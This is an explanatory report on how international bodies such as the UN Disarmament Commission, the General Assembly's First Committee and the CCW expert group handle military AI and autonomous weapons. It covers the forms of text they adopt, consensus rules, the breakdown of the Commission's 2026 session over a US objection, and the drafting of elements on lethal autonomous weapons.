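# What international bodies can recommend on AI risk, and why states struggle to agree

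## The kinds of text a body can adopt, and how states decide

Governments have discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in international bodies for more than a decade. They began with autonomous weapons, and since 2023 they have also discussed military AI in general, from targeting software to nuclear command. The United Nations (UN) handles civilian AI in a separate process. The talks on military AI have produced principles, reports, declarations and resolutions, but no treaty yet. Nearly all of these texts advise states without creating a legal duty. What a body can adopt depends a good deal on how it makes decisions, and the usual method in disarmament lets a single state block a text.

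The oldest worry on the agenda is the lethal autonomous weapon system, which can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Many states fear that no human will adequately control such a weapon or answer for what it does. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General reported on other military uses of AI, after 31 states had sent him their views. According to the summary of his report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), states expected commanders to have less time for targeting decisions, and they feared miscalculation and unintended escalation. The Secretary-General's disarmament advisers warned that armed forces might rush poorly tested systems into use and that soldiers might trust a machine's output too readily (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2025). Delegations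 also worry that autonomous weapons will spread to armed groups. With the most advanced civilian models, the concern is loss of control, which the European Union's code of practice for developers describes as people losing the ability to control, modify or shut down a model.

### From a chair's summary to a treaty

Nine forms cover most of what states have adopted or proposed on these risks. In rough order of closeness to law, they are:

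| Form | What it is | What a state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | An account of a meeting that the chair issues on the chair's own responsibility and that no state has approved | Nothing |
| Scientific assessment | A report by independent experts on the evidence | Nothing, though it may find the findings hard to ignore |
| Guiding principles | Short general statements of what states accept | Square its own policy with them, as it reads them |
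| Transparency and confidence-building measures | Voluntary notifications, reports and contact points that reduce misperception | Share information, if it chooses to |
| Political declaration | A joint public promise by the governments that endorse it | Keep its word, with no court to enforce it |
| General Assembly resolution | A recommendation from the UN's 193 member states | Consider the advice |
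| Agreed elements of an instrument | Building blocks for a possible future text | Accept them as a basis for further talks |
| Negotiating mandate | An agreed instruction to negotiate, often with a deadline | Let the talks begin, without promising to accept the result |
| Treaty | A legally binding instrument | Comply, once it has ratified |

A form's place in this order is a poor guide to its practical effect, and neighbouring forms can swap places. A detailed set of confidence-building measures may change what armed forces do more than a vague declaration would. A text near the bottom of the scale does not always reflect a modest ambition. When talks fail, a chair's summary is often the only text left, and the General Assembly requires one from its Disarmament Commission whenever the members cannot agree on an agenda item.

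Some texts are useful because they don't require states to do anything. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 members, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Political declarations are useful for a different reason: states that don't sign them cannot block them. At France's AI summit in February 2025, 62 states signed the final declaration even though the United Kingdom and the United States declined.

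General Assembly resolutions are also recommendations, but they can assign work to the UN's own staff. In a 2024 resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and in a 2025 resolution it made his report the starting point for three days of discussion in Geneva.

Near the top of the scale, a few words in a mandate can matter a great deal. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, has an expert group on autonomous weapons. From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument and again left its legal nature open. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called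 this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding law.

### Political promises and legal duties

A government that breaks a treaty violates international law, but if it breaks a political commitment, other governments can complain but have no legal claim. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts for developing and codifying international law, is trying to state the difference precisely. In June 2026 its drafting committee proposed defining a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement whose participants are states or international organisations and which "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law.

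The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), the committee chair's account of the draft, reports that some members pointed to treaty interpretation, where a non-binding agreement can count as evidence of how the parties to an older treaty understand it. On this view, a non-binding text on autonomous weapons could affect how lawyers read the existing rules of war. The committee has left the details for later sessions.

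Soft texts also carry weight because diplomats reuse their wording in later negotiations. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes how delegations treat wording from earlier consensus texts as "agreed language" that they can reuse without negotiating it again. This reuse builds a shared vocabulary. For example, the CCW group accepted years ago, as a guiding principle, that the right kind of human involvement depends on the context in which a weapon operates, and its later drafts repeated the idea. Agreed language does not always last, however, and in nuclear disarmament talks some states now refuse phrases they once accepted.

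Voluntary texts may also create a routine of reporting and review. In June 2025, Russia told a meeting on a UN framework for the safe management of ammunition that it did not consider itself bound by any political or legal obligation under the framework and would not submit reports. Such an explicit refusal suggests that Russia took the framework seriously.

States that want a treaty often see the same flexibility as the problem. They suspect that a declaration lets a government claim to have acted, and that the pressure for binding rules then fades. The history of small arms control gives them some support. States initially envisaged a 2001 UN conference as a negotiation on a legally binding instrument, but it ended with a political programme of action, though it is unclear whether a treaty was ever achievable. On autonomous weapons, several states see no need for a treaty, so in their view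 a non-binding text does not displace one. They hold that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons, and that the useful work is to clarify how it applies.

### Consensus, votes and reservations

Consensus means that a body adopts a decision without a vote and without a formal objection from any participating state. Unanimity requires every state to say yes, whereas a state can join a consensus by staying silent about a text it dislikes. In 2018, a review conference on small arms adopted its final document by 98 votes to none. Two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition, and those paragraphs had gone to a vote, so the result was unanimous but not, strictly speaking, a consensus.

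A state with misgivings has ways to let a text pass and put its disagreement on record. The milder way is an explanation of vote or position. In 2013 France and the United Kingdom joined consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development, then explained that they found its claim of a "symbiotic relationship" between the two questionable. The sharper way is to dissociate. In July 2025 the United States allowed a UN working group on cyber security to adopt its final report but dissociated itself from four paragraphs, because it rejected the references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. (Diplomats loosely call all this "reserving" a position; in treaty law a reservation is a formal statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for the state that makes it.)

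These devices preserve consensus but somewhat weaken its content. Ebo and Prizeman worry about an "à la carte" approach in which each state picks the parts it likes, and note that later negotiators are less inclined to treat a passage as agreed if a state has dissociated from it.

Under consensus, the right to object protects each state from being outvoted, but it also lets any state block all the others. The case for consensus is that disarmament directly affects each state's security, and a rule on weapons does little if the states that hold them stay away. On the other side, Canada complained in January 2025 of "de facto vetoes", and Mexico has argued that consensus can no longer be an imperative.

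In a hypothetical case, ten states are considering three drafts on military AI: a mandate to negotiate a treaty, a set of confidence-building measures with yearly reports, and a page of guiding principles. Six states prefer them in that order and would accept any of the three. Three prefer the confidence-building measures, then the principles, and would object to the treaty mandate. One wants the principles and would object to anything stronger.

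| Draft | States that accept it | States that object |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty mandate | 6 | 4 |
| Confidence-building measures | 9 | 1 |
| Guiding principles | 10 | 0 |

If a simple majority decides, the treaty mandate passes by six votes to four. If the rules require two thirds, the mandate falls one vote short and the confidence-building measures pass by nine to one. Under consensus, only the principles pass, although nine of the ten states prefer the confidence-building measures to the principles and six rank the principles last.

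The three states that dislike the treaty mandate may never have to say so if the tenth objects first. Ebo and Prizeman observe that delegations "hide behind" a lone objector, which makes opposition look narrower than it is. The meeting could also end with no agreement at all if one of the six treaty supporters decides that bare principles would only reduce the pressure for a treaty, and objects to them too.

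Weakening a text therefore does not guarantee its adoption. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in May 2026 for the third time running. Negotiators had repeatedly diluted the draft, removing the passages on North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for American and Russian talks on a new arms treaty. The conference's rules permit a vote by two-thirds majority once efforts at consensus have run out, but the parties have never used it to adopt a decision. Most of them think an outcome without consensus would carry little political weight.

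The six treaty supporters in the example could also take their draft to a body that votes, as real states have done several times. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A majority can create a treaty this way, but it cannot make the objectors join. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons with 122 votes in favour, but no nuclear-weapon state took part, and France said the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of a single weapon. Supporters of the ban wanted to increase the pressure on those states, so by the supporters' own standard the nuclear powers' absence limited the result but perhaps did not make it a failure.

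### The bodies

The General Assembly's First Committee, in New York, deals with disarmament and international security and includes all 193 member states. It can vote on drafts and often does. At its 2025 session, members voted on 49 of the 63 drafts they adopted and held 160 separate votes on individual paragraphs. The full Assembly then makes the final decision.

The Disarmament Commission has the same members but a different job, which is to make recommendations. The United Nations' *Report of the Disarmament Commission for 2024* (2024) restates the instruction to reach them by consensus "insofar as possible". The commission meets for three weeks each April and normally discusses two subjects over three years, according to *United Nations Disarmament Commission*, a guide by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. In 2023 the members agreed on confidence-building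 measures for outer space but not on nuclear disarmament. In April 2026 the chair had to suspend the opening meeting after the United States objected to an agenda item on emerging technologies, according to Europa Press' *Suspendida la sesión de la Comisión de Desarme de la ONU* (2026).

The CCW also works by consensus. Its parties include militarily important states that doubt the need for new rules, so agreement is slow, but any text it adopts has been accepted by those states. Its Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons is open to all parties. Other UN groups of governmental experts have a limited membership and formally advise the Secretary-General, but they also need every expert to accept their recommendations. A single objection has sometimes prevented a substantive report.

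Some governments work outside these bodies. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, and the United States launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023. Willing states can move faster in such settings. The Secretary-General's report records the opposing view that initiatives outside the UN risk fragmentation and may undermine more inclusive efforts.

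The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is nominally the main forum. It has 65 members and describes itself as the "single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum". Reaching Critical Will notes that its members completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Their last substantive negotiation produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but they could not adopt it by consensus. Australia therefore took the treaty to the General Assembly, which approved it by vote, with India against. Both Australia and Russia insisted that bypassing the Conference in this way must not set a precedent.

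Since then the members have disagreed about what to negotiate. Some want to start with a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, others with a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, and others with a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. No programme of work has satisfied all of them, and one objection is enough to keep any negotiation from starting. In decisions of 2022 and 2024, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), the members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" and set up five subsidiary bodies for discussion. Each body had to agree its report by consensus, and the full Conference then had to adopt the report by consensus too.

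The rule also applies to procedural decisions. In 2024 the Conference received 39 requests from non-members to take part in its work. The members admitted 22 and could not agree on the rest.

The Conference on Disarmament's 2026 agenda covers nuclear weapons, outer space, new weapons of mass destruction and a few general items, none of which mentions AI. Members could still raise the subject, and in February 2026 the Holy See asked there for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. In the same speech, its envoy said that the Conference had for years "been held hostage to a stalemate" (Crux, 2026). Such deadlock is part of why expert groups, whose formal role is to advise, have in practice become places to negotiate.

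To compare texts from these different places, one can ask what form each text took, what rule states used to decide on it, who objected and why, and what survived from earlier drafts. An objector's reasons can have little to do with the subject, as with the American position on gender in a report about cyber security. The final wording has to be compared with the earlier drafts because a text that every state accepted may have lost the passages that most of them wanted.

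## The Disarmament Commission's attempt at common understandings

Between 2024 and 2026, the Disarmament Commission tried to agree on recommendations about emerging technologies, including AI. Its members talked for two years and then could not formally open the third and last session, so they left no successive drafts to compare. The best evidence of what members wanted is the chair's summaries from April 2024 and April 2025, and delegations' statements as the process broke down.

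### The task and the rule

The General Assembly gave the UN Disarmament Commission its advisory role in 1978, at a special session on disarmament. In a later resolution, quoted in the Commission's report on its 2024 session, the Assembly asked members to "make every effort to achieve specific recommendations" on the items before them. The resolution did not name the two subjects for 2024, so the members had to choose them. They kept nuclear disarmament as one and agreed on "recommendations on common understandings related to emerging technologies in the context of international security" as the other. They gave each subject a working group.

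The instruction to reach consensus "insofar as possible" literally allows a vote when consensus fails, but in practice members have treated consensus as a requirement. In a press release, the United Nations (2009) described the Commission as unable to produce a formal output without it. Members also require consensus to adopt the agenda, which they do afresh each year, even in the middle of a cycle. The yearly adoption of the agenda ultimately decided the outcome, and members never applied the consensus rule to matters of substance.

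Some governments liked the Commission because of its consensus rule. In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued for discussing military AI there because every member state's views on "such a sensitive issue" would count. It added that the parameters of the Commission's work were long agreed and needed no further approval, which proved too optimistic.

### What delegations proposed

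The working group spent most of its first year surveying AI and autonomous systems, digital technologies, biology and chemistry, space, and electromagnetic and materials technologies, with experts presenting on each. According to the UN Disarmament Commission's *Chair's summary* (2024), many delegations then asked for a narrower scope so that the next session could work towards substantive recommendations. For 2025, the group's chair, Julia Rodriguez of El Salvador, sent delegations guiding questions in advance, and the group brainstormed possible common understandings.

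The table lists the main ideas in the UN Disarmament Commission's *Chair's summary* (2025). Rodriguez named no states, but her wording gives a rough idea of how much support each idea had.

| Proposal | What it would ask of states | Support that the chair recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability of international law | Accept that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law cover new technologies | Several delegations |
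| Two-tier rule | Neither develop nor use technology that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and use the rest lawfully | A suggestion |
| Human control | Keep meaningful human control, especially over the use of force | Several delegations |
| Notification | Tell other states about tests and deployments | A suggestion |
| Technical exchange | Share technical information voluntarily | A suggestion |
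| Periodic reports | Report on national laws, regulations and policies | A suggestion |
| Risk assessment | Assess and reduce risks while developing any new technology | A view |
| Codes of conduct | Adopt codes for scientists | A suggestion |
| Capacity building | Help states take a meaningful part in talks on governance | Delegations in general |

When the 2025 session closed, Iran complained that the chair's paper on nuclear disarmament and the summary on technology did not reflect the range of states' positions, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Session, Disarmament Commission Approves by Consensus Draft Reports to General Assembly* (2025).

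Affirming that international law applies was probably the easiest of these ideas to accept and the one that would make the least difference. Several delegations pointed out that how the law applies to new technologies still needed discussion.

The two-tier rule came from the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons. The first tier forbids what cannot be used in accordance with humanitarian law, and the second requires that everything else stay within the law. This test makes sense for a weapon, because one can ask whether a particular system can tell soldiers from civilians. It is harder to apply to a technology, because the same language model can schedule deliveries, summarise intelligence or propose targets. Nearly every technology has some lawful use, so a first tier written for technologies in general might forbid almost nothing. Delegations had also stressed in 2024 that weapons which cannot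 comply with humanitarian law are already prohibited. The 2025 suggestion mainly extended that point from using such technology to developing it.

Delegations meant different things by human control. In 2024 many wanted human control and accountability at all stages of an AI system's life, and one view was that AI systems must be subject to human intervention at every stage. Taken literally, the demand for intervention would rule out much ordinary automation. In 2025 several delegations spoke of "meaningful human control", which they considered most important where force is used and did not limit to AI.

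The transparency proposals rested largely on trust. Rodriguez noted that many emerging technologies are widely available, hard to supervise and outside any international verification regime. Other states can often detect a missile test, but they would be unlikely to notice if an army deployed a new targeting model without notifying anyone. Periodic reports on national rules look more practical, since much of their content is public anyway. But in 2024 there was already a call for any such measure to take national legislation into account, which could give a reluctant government grounds to withhold information.

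Several delegations also wanted the Commission to recommend voluntary safeguards in testing, training and evaluation. This idea most directly addresses the fear that armed forces will rush poorly tested systems into use. States could follow such safeguards without revealing what they had built. Others proposed that states share lessons from their legal reviews, in which a government decides whether a new weapon is lawful.

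Several delegations also noted that AI could help verify arms control agreements. The 2025 summary records a view that the Commission should consider only benefits of this kind and leave the risks aside.

### Where they disagreed

After two years, the working group had not agreed on a definition of "emerging technologies" or on which technologies count as emerging. This matters more for some recommendations than for others. States can affirm international law without a definition, but a promise to give notice when they deploy "emerging technologies" means little until they know which technologies it covers.

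Many delegations preferred recommendations broad enough for every technology, and many had explained in 2024 that conclusions should stay relevant as new technologies appear. There was also a view that the group should address technologies that already present immediate challenges, and several delegations named AI and quantum technologies as possible subjects. Broad recommendations tend to become statements that nobody needs to act on, but specific ones would have taken the Commission into subjects that other forums already handled. The CCW's expert group was already handling autonomous weapons, and many delegations did not want to prejudge its work. Cyber security also had its own working group, and there was a view in 2024 that this was the single intergovernmental mechanism for the subject.

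A few subjects remained open. No dedicated UN process covered quantum technologies, and one view in 2024 was that the CCW group dealt only with autonomous weapons, not other military uses of AI. The second gap had narrowed by April 2026, because the General Assembly had arranged informal exchanges on military AI for that June. The Commission could still have examined combinations of technologies, such as AI and biology, which the Secretary-General thought had received too little attention elsewhere.

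Several delegations wanted the legal form to combine existing law, binding obligations for certain technologies, and voluntary norms. Others considered voluntary norms inadequate, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, whose confidence-building measures they judged insufficient. They wanted binding instruments to ensure that emerging technologies served "exclusively" peaceful purposes. The Commission cannot negotiate a treaty, though it could in principle recommend that states negotiate one. But a text limiting these technologies to peaceful uses had almost no chance of consensus, because armed forces were already using AI, as the 2024 summary noted.

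States divided along different lines over access. Delegations broadly shared the worry that these technologies would reach armed groups and terrorists, and several wanted stronger export controls. Others objected that export control regimes should not become tools for monopolising technology. In 2024 many delegations had called access for developing countries essential and asked for technology transfer. A recommendation could have mentioned both concerns, but governments could not have used it to decide which export licences to refuse.

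When the 2025 session ended, the working group had a list of ideas but no agreed text. It had one session left, in which it could perhaps agree on a modest set of recommendations on international law, human responsibility, voluntary exchange of information and capacity building.

### April 2026

The provisional agenda for that session, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists under 13 November 2025, again included emerging technologies as item 5. The item had the same title as in the UN Disarmament Commission's report on its 2025 session. Members had adopted the 2025 agenda, and *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States had raised no apparent objection to the subject.

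At the Disarmament Commission's opening meeting on 6 April 2026, the American delegation refused to accept emerging technology on the agenda and asked the Commission to remove the working group. The delegation argued that the Commission was the wrong forum and that the UN was seeking "centralized governance" within the disarmament framework. Europa Press reported that China called emerging technologies a crucial subject for disarmament and that Cuba complained of obstruction. Brazil, Egypt, South Africa, Russia and Iran supported the agenda as it stood and warned against procedural manoeuvres to change it.

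The United Nations' *Disarmament Commission*, a page of press summaries, reports that members could not adopt the agenda and suspended the meeting until the following afternoon. Further consultations did not help. By 9 April delegations were meeting informally under a vice-chair from Senegal and delivering general statements, without convening either working group. They also held informal talks on the Commission's working methods, for which the General Assembly had asked them to set aside three days.

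The session should have run until 24 April and completed the cycle, but the cycle ended without recommendations on nuclear disarmament or technology. The reported American objection concerned only technology, but it affected both subjects because a single agenda covered both working groups.

### The American case and the replies

The United States had explained its position on AI five months earlier. The prepared text of its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". It said that the President rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance over AI, and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. The United States offered to work with other countries to foster innovation while resisting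 "unnecessary restrictions".

The United States also argued on military grounds that reliable AI gives commanders a better picture of the battlefield, which reduces unintentional harm, and that it will increase confidence in arms control agreements. If this is right, a restriction that slows the adoption of AI could lead to more deaths. The delegation said that the United States was already setting the "gold standard" for responsible military use.

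An obvious reply is that the Commission controls nothing. Most of the measures on its list were voluntary, and the United States could have refused any text at the end of the session. The item also covered quantum technology and biology, and an objection about AI does not obviously apply to those.

The American fear had some basis in the discussions, though. In 2024 one view was that initiatives led by individual states should come under the UN, and in 2025 one view was that states should avoid governance initiatives outside it. The American political declaration of 2023 is one such initiative. Recommendations can also supply language for later, stricter texts. A government that rejects any UN role in governing AI may therefore see a disadvantage in negotiating even mild advice, because by taking part it accepts that the UN is a proper place to give that advice. This is an inference from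 the American position, and the October statement did not mention the Commission.

The argument that the Commission was the wrong forum is harder to assess. Other states had conceded the risk of duplication, and better forums existed for several of the technologies. But in its October statement, the United States did not name a UN body that would be right for AI. It was unwilling to let the UN govern AI but willing to discuss cyber security there, and in the same statement it called it important for UN members to continue promoting a secure cyberspace through the First Committee.

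Germany's reply was mainly about the Commission itself. Germany (2026) strongly regretted that the Commission could not fulfil its mandate to exchange ideas and formulate recommendations, a task it placed "at the core of multilateralism". It agreed that the Commission should complement other processes without duplicating them, and it saw merit in discussing mutual trust and confidence-building measures there. In its *EU Statement* (2026), dated the day of the American objection, the European Union said it was willing to help turn the technology group's discussions into recommendations.

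In its statement of 9 April, the Russian Federation (2026) also expressed deep regret and still considered the Commission an "optimal forum" for discussing new technologies in the context of international security. But it saw no convincing grounds for further restrictions or prohibitions on weapons that use AI, and held that existing international law was sufficient. It called human control a vital element in complying with the law but left the forms and methods of control to each state. It wanted common terminology and closer positions on how the law applies, and it wanted autonomous weapons, space and biotechnology to be discussed in their own forums.

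Russia and the United States disagreed about whether the Commission should discuss AI, but both were wary of new limits on its military use. If the session had gone ahead, Russia would have had to say which wording on human control it could accept. After the United States objected, Russia could express regret at the lack of recommendations without having to negotiate any. It is impossible to know whether the two governments would have blocked a text with little substance, or whether other states would have objected to it as too weak.

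Speaking for the UN secretariat, Adedeji Ebo expressed "profound disappointment" and described a "tangible loss" (Ebo (2026), in *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission*). He warned that by failing to open a space for deliberation, members reinforced the claim that the UN is obsolete. On technology, he argued that some fields, such as cyber security and outer space, have seen robust UN discussion while others still lack a dedicated forum. He also thought the Commission could develop common language that would make progress possible elsewhere. A government worried about where UN language on AI might lead would presumably see that possibility as a reason for caution.

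### Refusing an agenda

A state can obstruct more by rejecting the agenda than by rejecting a draft text. Rejecting the agenda on the first day prevents formal discussion from starting, and the state does not have to explain which recommendation it would have found unacceptable, although everyone can see that it objected. If a state instead rejects a draft on the last day, the debate has already taken place, the draft and usually a summary remain, and delegates have at least learned which passages were the problem.

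The Commission had faced this problem before. According to a United Nations press release at the time, the provisional agenda for 2004 left both subjects blank, one for nuclear and one for conventional disarmament, and the chair suspended the meeting to continue informal talks. Informal negotiations on the agenda then replaced the regular three-week session (Reaching Critical Will's *Disarmament Commission 2004*). Members could not agree on subjects for 2005 either (Reaching Critical Will's *Disarmament Commission 2005*).

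In July 2005, members of the Disarmament Commission nearly agreed on an agenda for 2006. According to the United Nations' *No Agreement in Disarmament Commission on Provisional Agenda for 2006 Substantive Session* (2005), they appeared to have reached agreement during the week, but it collapsed in the final hour because one delegation proposed an amendment to the nuclear item. The second item was also disputed. In a verbatim record published by the Commission, a delegate, apparently American, argued that a group of governmental experts was about to deal with verification and that the Commission should find a topic the international community was not already addressing. Members adopted an agenda on 12 December 2005, after three years without one by Reaching Critical Will's count.

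The 2005 argument about duplication resembles the American claim in 2026 that the Commission was the wrong forum. But the delegate in 2005 had proposed a substitute subject, whereas the United States reportedly asked only to remove the item in 2026. The earlier dispute was also about what to start discussing, so states lost time but little finished work. In 2026 one state withdrew its agreement to a subject that members had discussed for two years and were due to conclude that month.

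An agreed agenda has never guaranteed a result. The cycle that followed the 2005 compromise ended in April 2008 without a formal document on either subject, and by 2009 the Commission had gone a decade without adopting new guidelines. The session that year also opened without an agreed agenda. The American objection certainly prevented an attempt at recommendations on AI, but this record makes it risky to assume that the attempt would have succeeded.

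Other states have used procedure to stop the Commission. In early 2020 Russia complained that the United States, as host of the UN, had denied a visa to the head of its delegation. The acting chair twice put off the organisational session, and the United States accused Russia of taking the Commission "hostage" (United Nations' *Disarmament Commission Postpones 2020 Organizational Session for Second Time in 2 Weeks* (2020)). The Commission held no substantive session between 2018 and 2022. Unlike the American objection in 2026, Russia's grievance did not concern the subjects under discussion.

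### Proposals for repair

Shortly before the 2026 session, France and Germany circulated *Strengthening the Working Methods of the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (2026), which described a gradual decline in the Commission's relevance and proposed electing its officers for a whole cycle instead of a year. The two countries also suggested replacing the three-week session with two weeks in April, or with two or three separate weeks spread over the year, and cutting the cycle from three years to two. Delegations would state their priorities and red lines and begin informal drafting in the first year, and finish the text in the second. In 2025, Mexico had made similar proposals for a two-week session and a two-year cycle.

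None of this affects the power to refuse an agenda. A shorter cycle might still have made a difference, because a two-year cycle begun in 2024 would have ended in April 2025, before the United States objected to the subject. But the group would have had to start drafting much earlier than it did, and might have failed to agree on the substance instead.

In its own paper, the Russian Federation (2026) opposed revising the Commission's working methods and defended both the three-week session and consensus. It argued that shorter sessions would leave less time for compromise and would hurt countries of the Global South most, since they can use multilateral forums to promote their priorities. Germany, by contrast, argued that small delegations struggle to follow long negotiations. Russia suspected that supporters of reform preferred "narrow" formats in which a few countries write non-binding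 principles as a substitute for international law. As proof that the existing methods work, it cited the Commission's recommendations of 2017 on conventional weapons and of 2023 on outer space. UNODA lists the paper under 8 April, two days after the American objection, but Russia evidently wrote it earlier, because in it Russia still looked forward to adopting recommendations on emerging technologies that month.

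The Commission still had defenders when the First Committee met in the autumn. In late October Azerbaijan called it a vital part of the disarmament system, according to Report's *Azerbaijan highlights UN Disarmament Commission's vital role* (2026). On 2 November the First Committee voted 180 to 2, with India and Israel against, to approve a draft by Pakistan and Belarus asking the Commission to consider principles for regional agreements on conventional arms. The Indian delegate objected that the Commission had already adopted three consensus texts in this area, in 1993, 1999 and 2017, and wondered whether the aim was merely to keep the UN's disarmament machinery busy (ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026)).

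## From guiding principles to agreed elements on autonomous weapons

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons left many successive drafts to compare, unlike the Disarmament Commission, which left none. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a history of the talks, the parties decided in 2016 to set up the group to build on earlier meetings of experts. Over the next ten years its members, agreeing on every step by consensus, went from a page of principles to a set of numbered provisions, some of which read like treaty law.

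### The guiding principles of 2019

The group agreed on ten principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed the full list that November. Most of the principles are about law. States affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that armed forces should operate them within a responsible chain of human command. A state that acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would be lawful, as far as the state's own obligations require. Other principles cover practical risks such as hacking, proliferation and terrorists acquiring the weapons. Under the principle added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" may take various forms, and its proper extent depends on the operational context and the weapon as a whole.

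No government had to change anything to accept the guiding principles. The legal ones mostly repeat duties states already had. Governments worried about over-regulation got statements that measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology and that states should consider whether the technology could help them comply with the law. Governments that wanted a treaty got a principle of human responsibility and an acknowledgement that the CCW was an appropriate place to deal with the subject. The phrase "human-machine interaction" suited everyone because it covers anything from approving each shot to writing the software.

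Suppose an army launches a drone that will search fifty square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank it recognises. One state could argue that the commander who launched it is responsible, that she acted within a chain of command, and that the necessary human-machine interaction took place when people set the target profile. Another could argue that nobody controls a weapon that picks its targets hours after launch. Both could cite the guiding principles, because states had not defined autonomous weapons, ruled out any type of them or agreed how much human involvement is enough.

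### The 2023 mandate

In 2023 the group came close to producing nothing. A Pakistani delegate later recalled sitting until one or two in the morning while the meeting went through the report asking "can you live with it?", after which delegations "ended up deleting almost everything". His account comes from a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). (The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so individual words may be wrong.)

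That November the CCW's parties gave the group a new three-year mandate, whereas earlier mandates had run for one year. They told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with "other possible measures". The parties did not record which state asked for which phrase, but it is fairly easy to guess from the states' known positions.

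The word "formulate" helped the states that wanted a treaty by committing the group to drafting, while "by consensus" protected the other states. "A set of elements" is less than an instrument, and in the final week France and Portugal both reminded colleagues that they could be flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty. But "of an instrument" at least suggested that the elements were meant for an eventual instrument.

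The parties probably could not have agreed on the sentence without the phrase "without prejudging its nature". Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and Türkiye has consistently said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Both could take part because the eventual instrument might be a political declaration. The phrase "other possible measures" also allowed such states to work on other things, such as exchanges of national practice. The parties also told the group to take the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, as an example. This acknowledged the states that want a treaty, but the same sentence also mentions "other options".

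### Drafting with a rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, heard proposals at the first session of 2024. For the second, he combined them into a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, with partial rewrites in between. UNODA (2026) lists versions of December 2025 and June 2026, then two drafts of the final report, of 7 July and 3 September.

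The chair sorted the provisions into boxes, one for each theme, so that delegates could work on the definition without settling human control at the same time. Square brackets marked words that were still open. Delegates accepted the rest provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This rule lets a state make a concession early, because it can withdraw the concession if it gets nothing in return, but it also keeps every sentence open until the last evening. In December 2025 only the opening words of the definition were in brackets, but states went on to change more than those words.

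The group met formally for thirty days over the three years, and much of the bargaining took place in informal consultations between sessions. Observers could attend only as long as states allowed it. On the first day of the final week, Russia accepted the rules of procedure for outside organisations only on condition that those organisations made no accusations against states, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

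A single text also gave states something to endorse together. In September 2025, 42 states declared in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that had said the same, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

In March 2026 delegates discussed where the elements should go in the final report. Pakistan preferred an annex, as in 2019, and Austria leaned the same way. Belgium feared that the text would be lost in what its delegate called a "deleting through consensus spree". It suggested drafting the report so that the group's work would survive without every delegation endorsing every word. Russia wanted the agreed ideas in the conclusions, which the group would adopt line by line, and the chair's July draft put them there.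 An annex might not have protected much of the text, since states would have had to agree on its contents too.

### What the draft contained in December 2025

The 18 December 2025 version of the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) had five parts. It opened with a "characterization", a term diplomats prefer to "definition" because it commits them to less. It described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a human had set the parameters of its targets, or if its user meant only to destroy objects, so the tank-hunting drone would have qualified.

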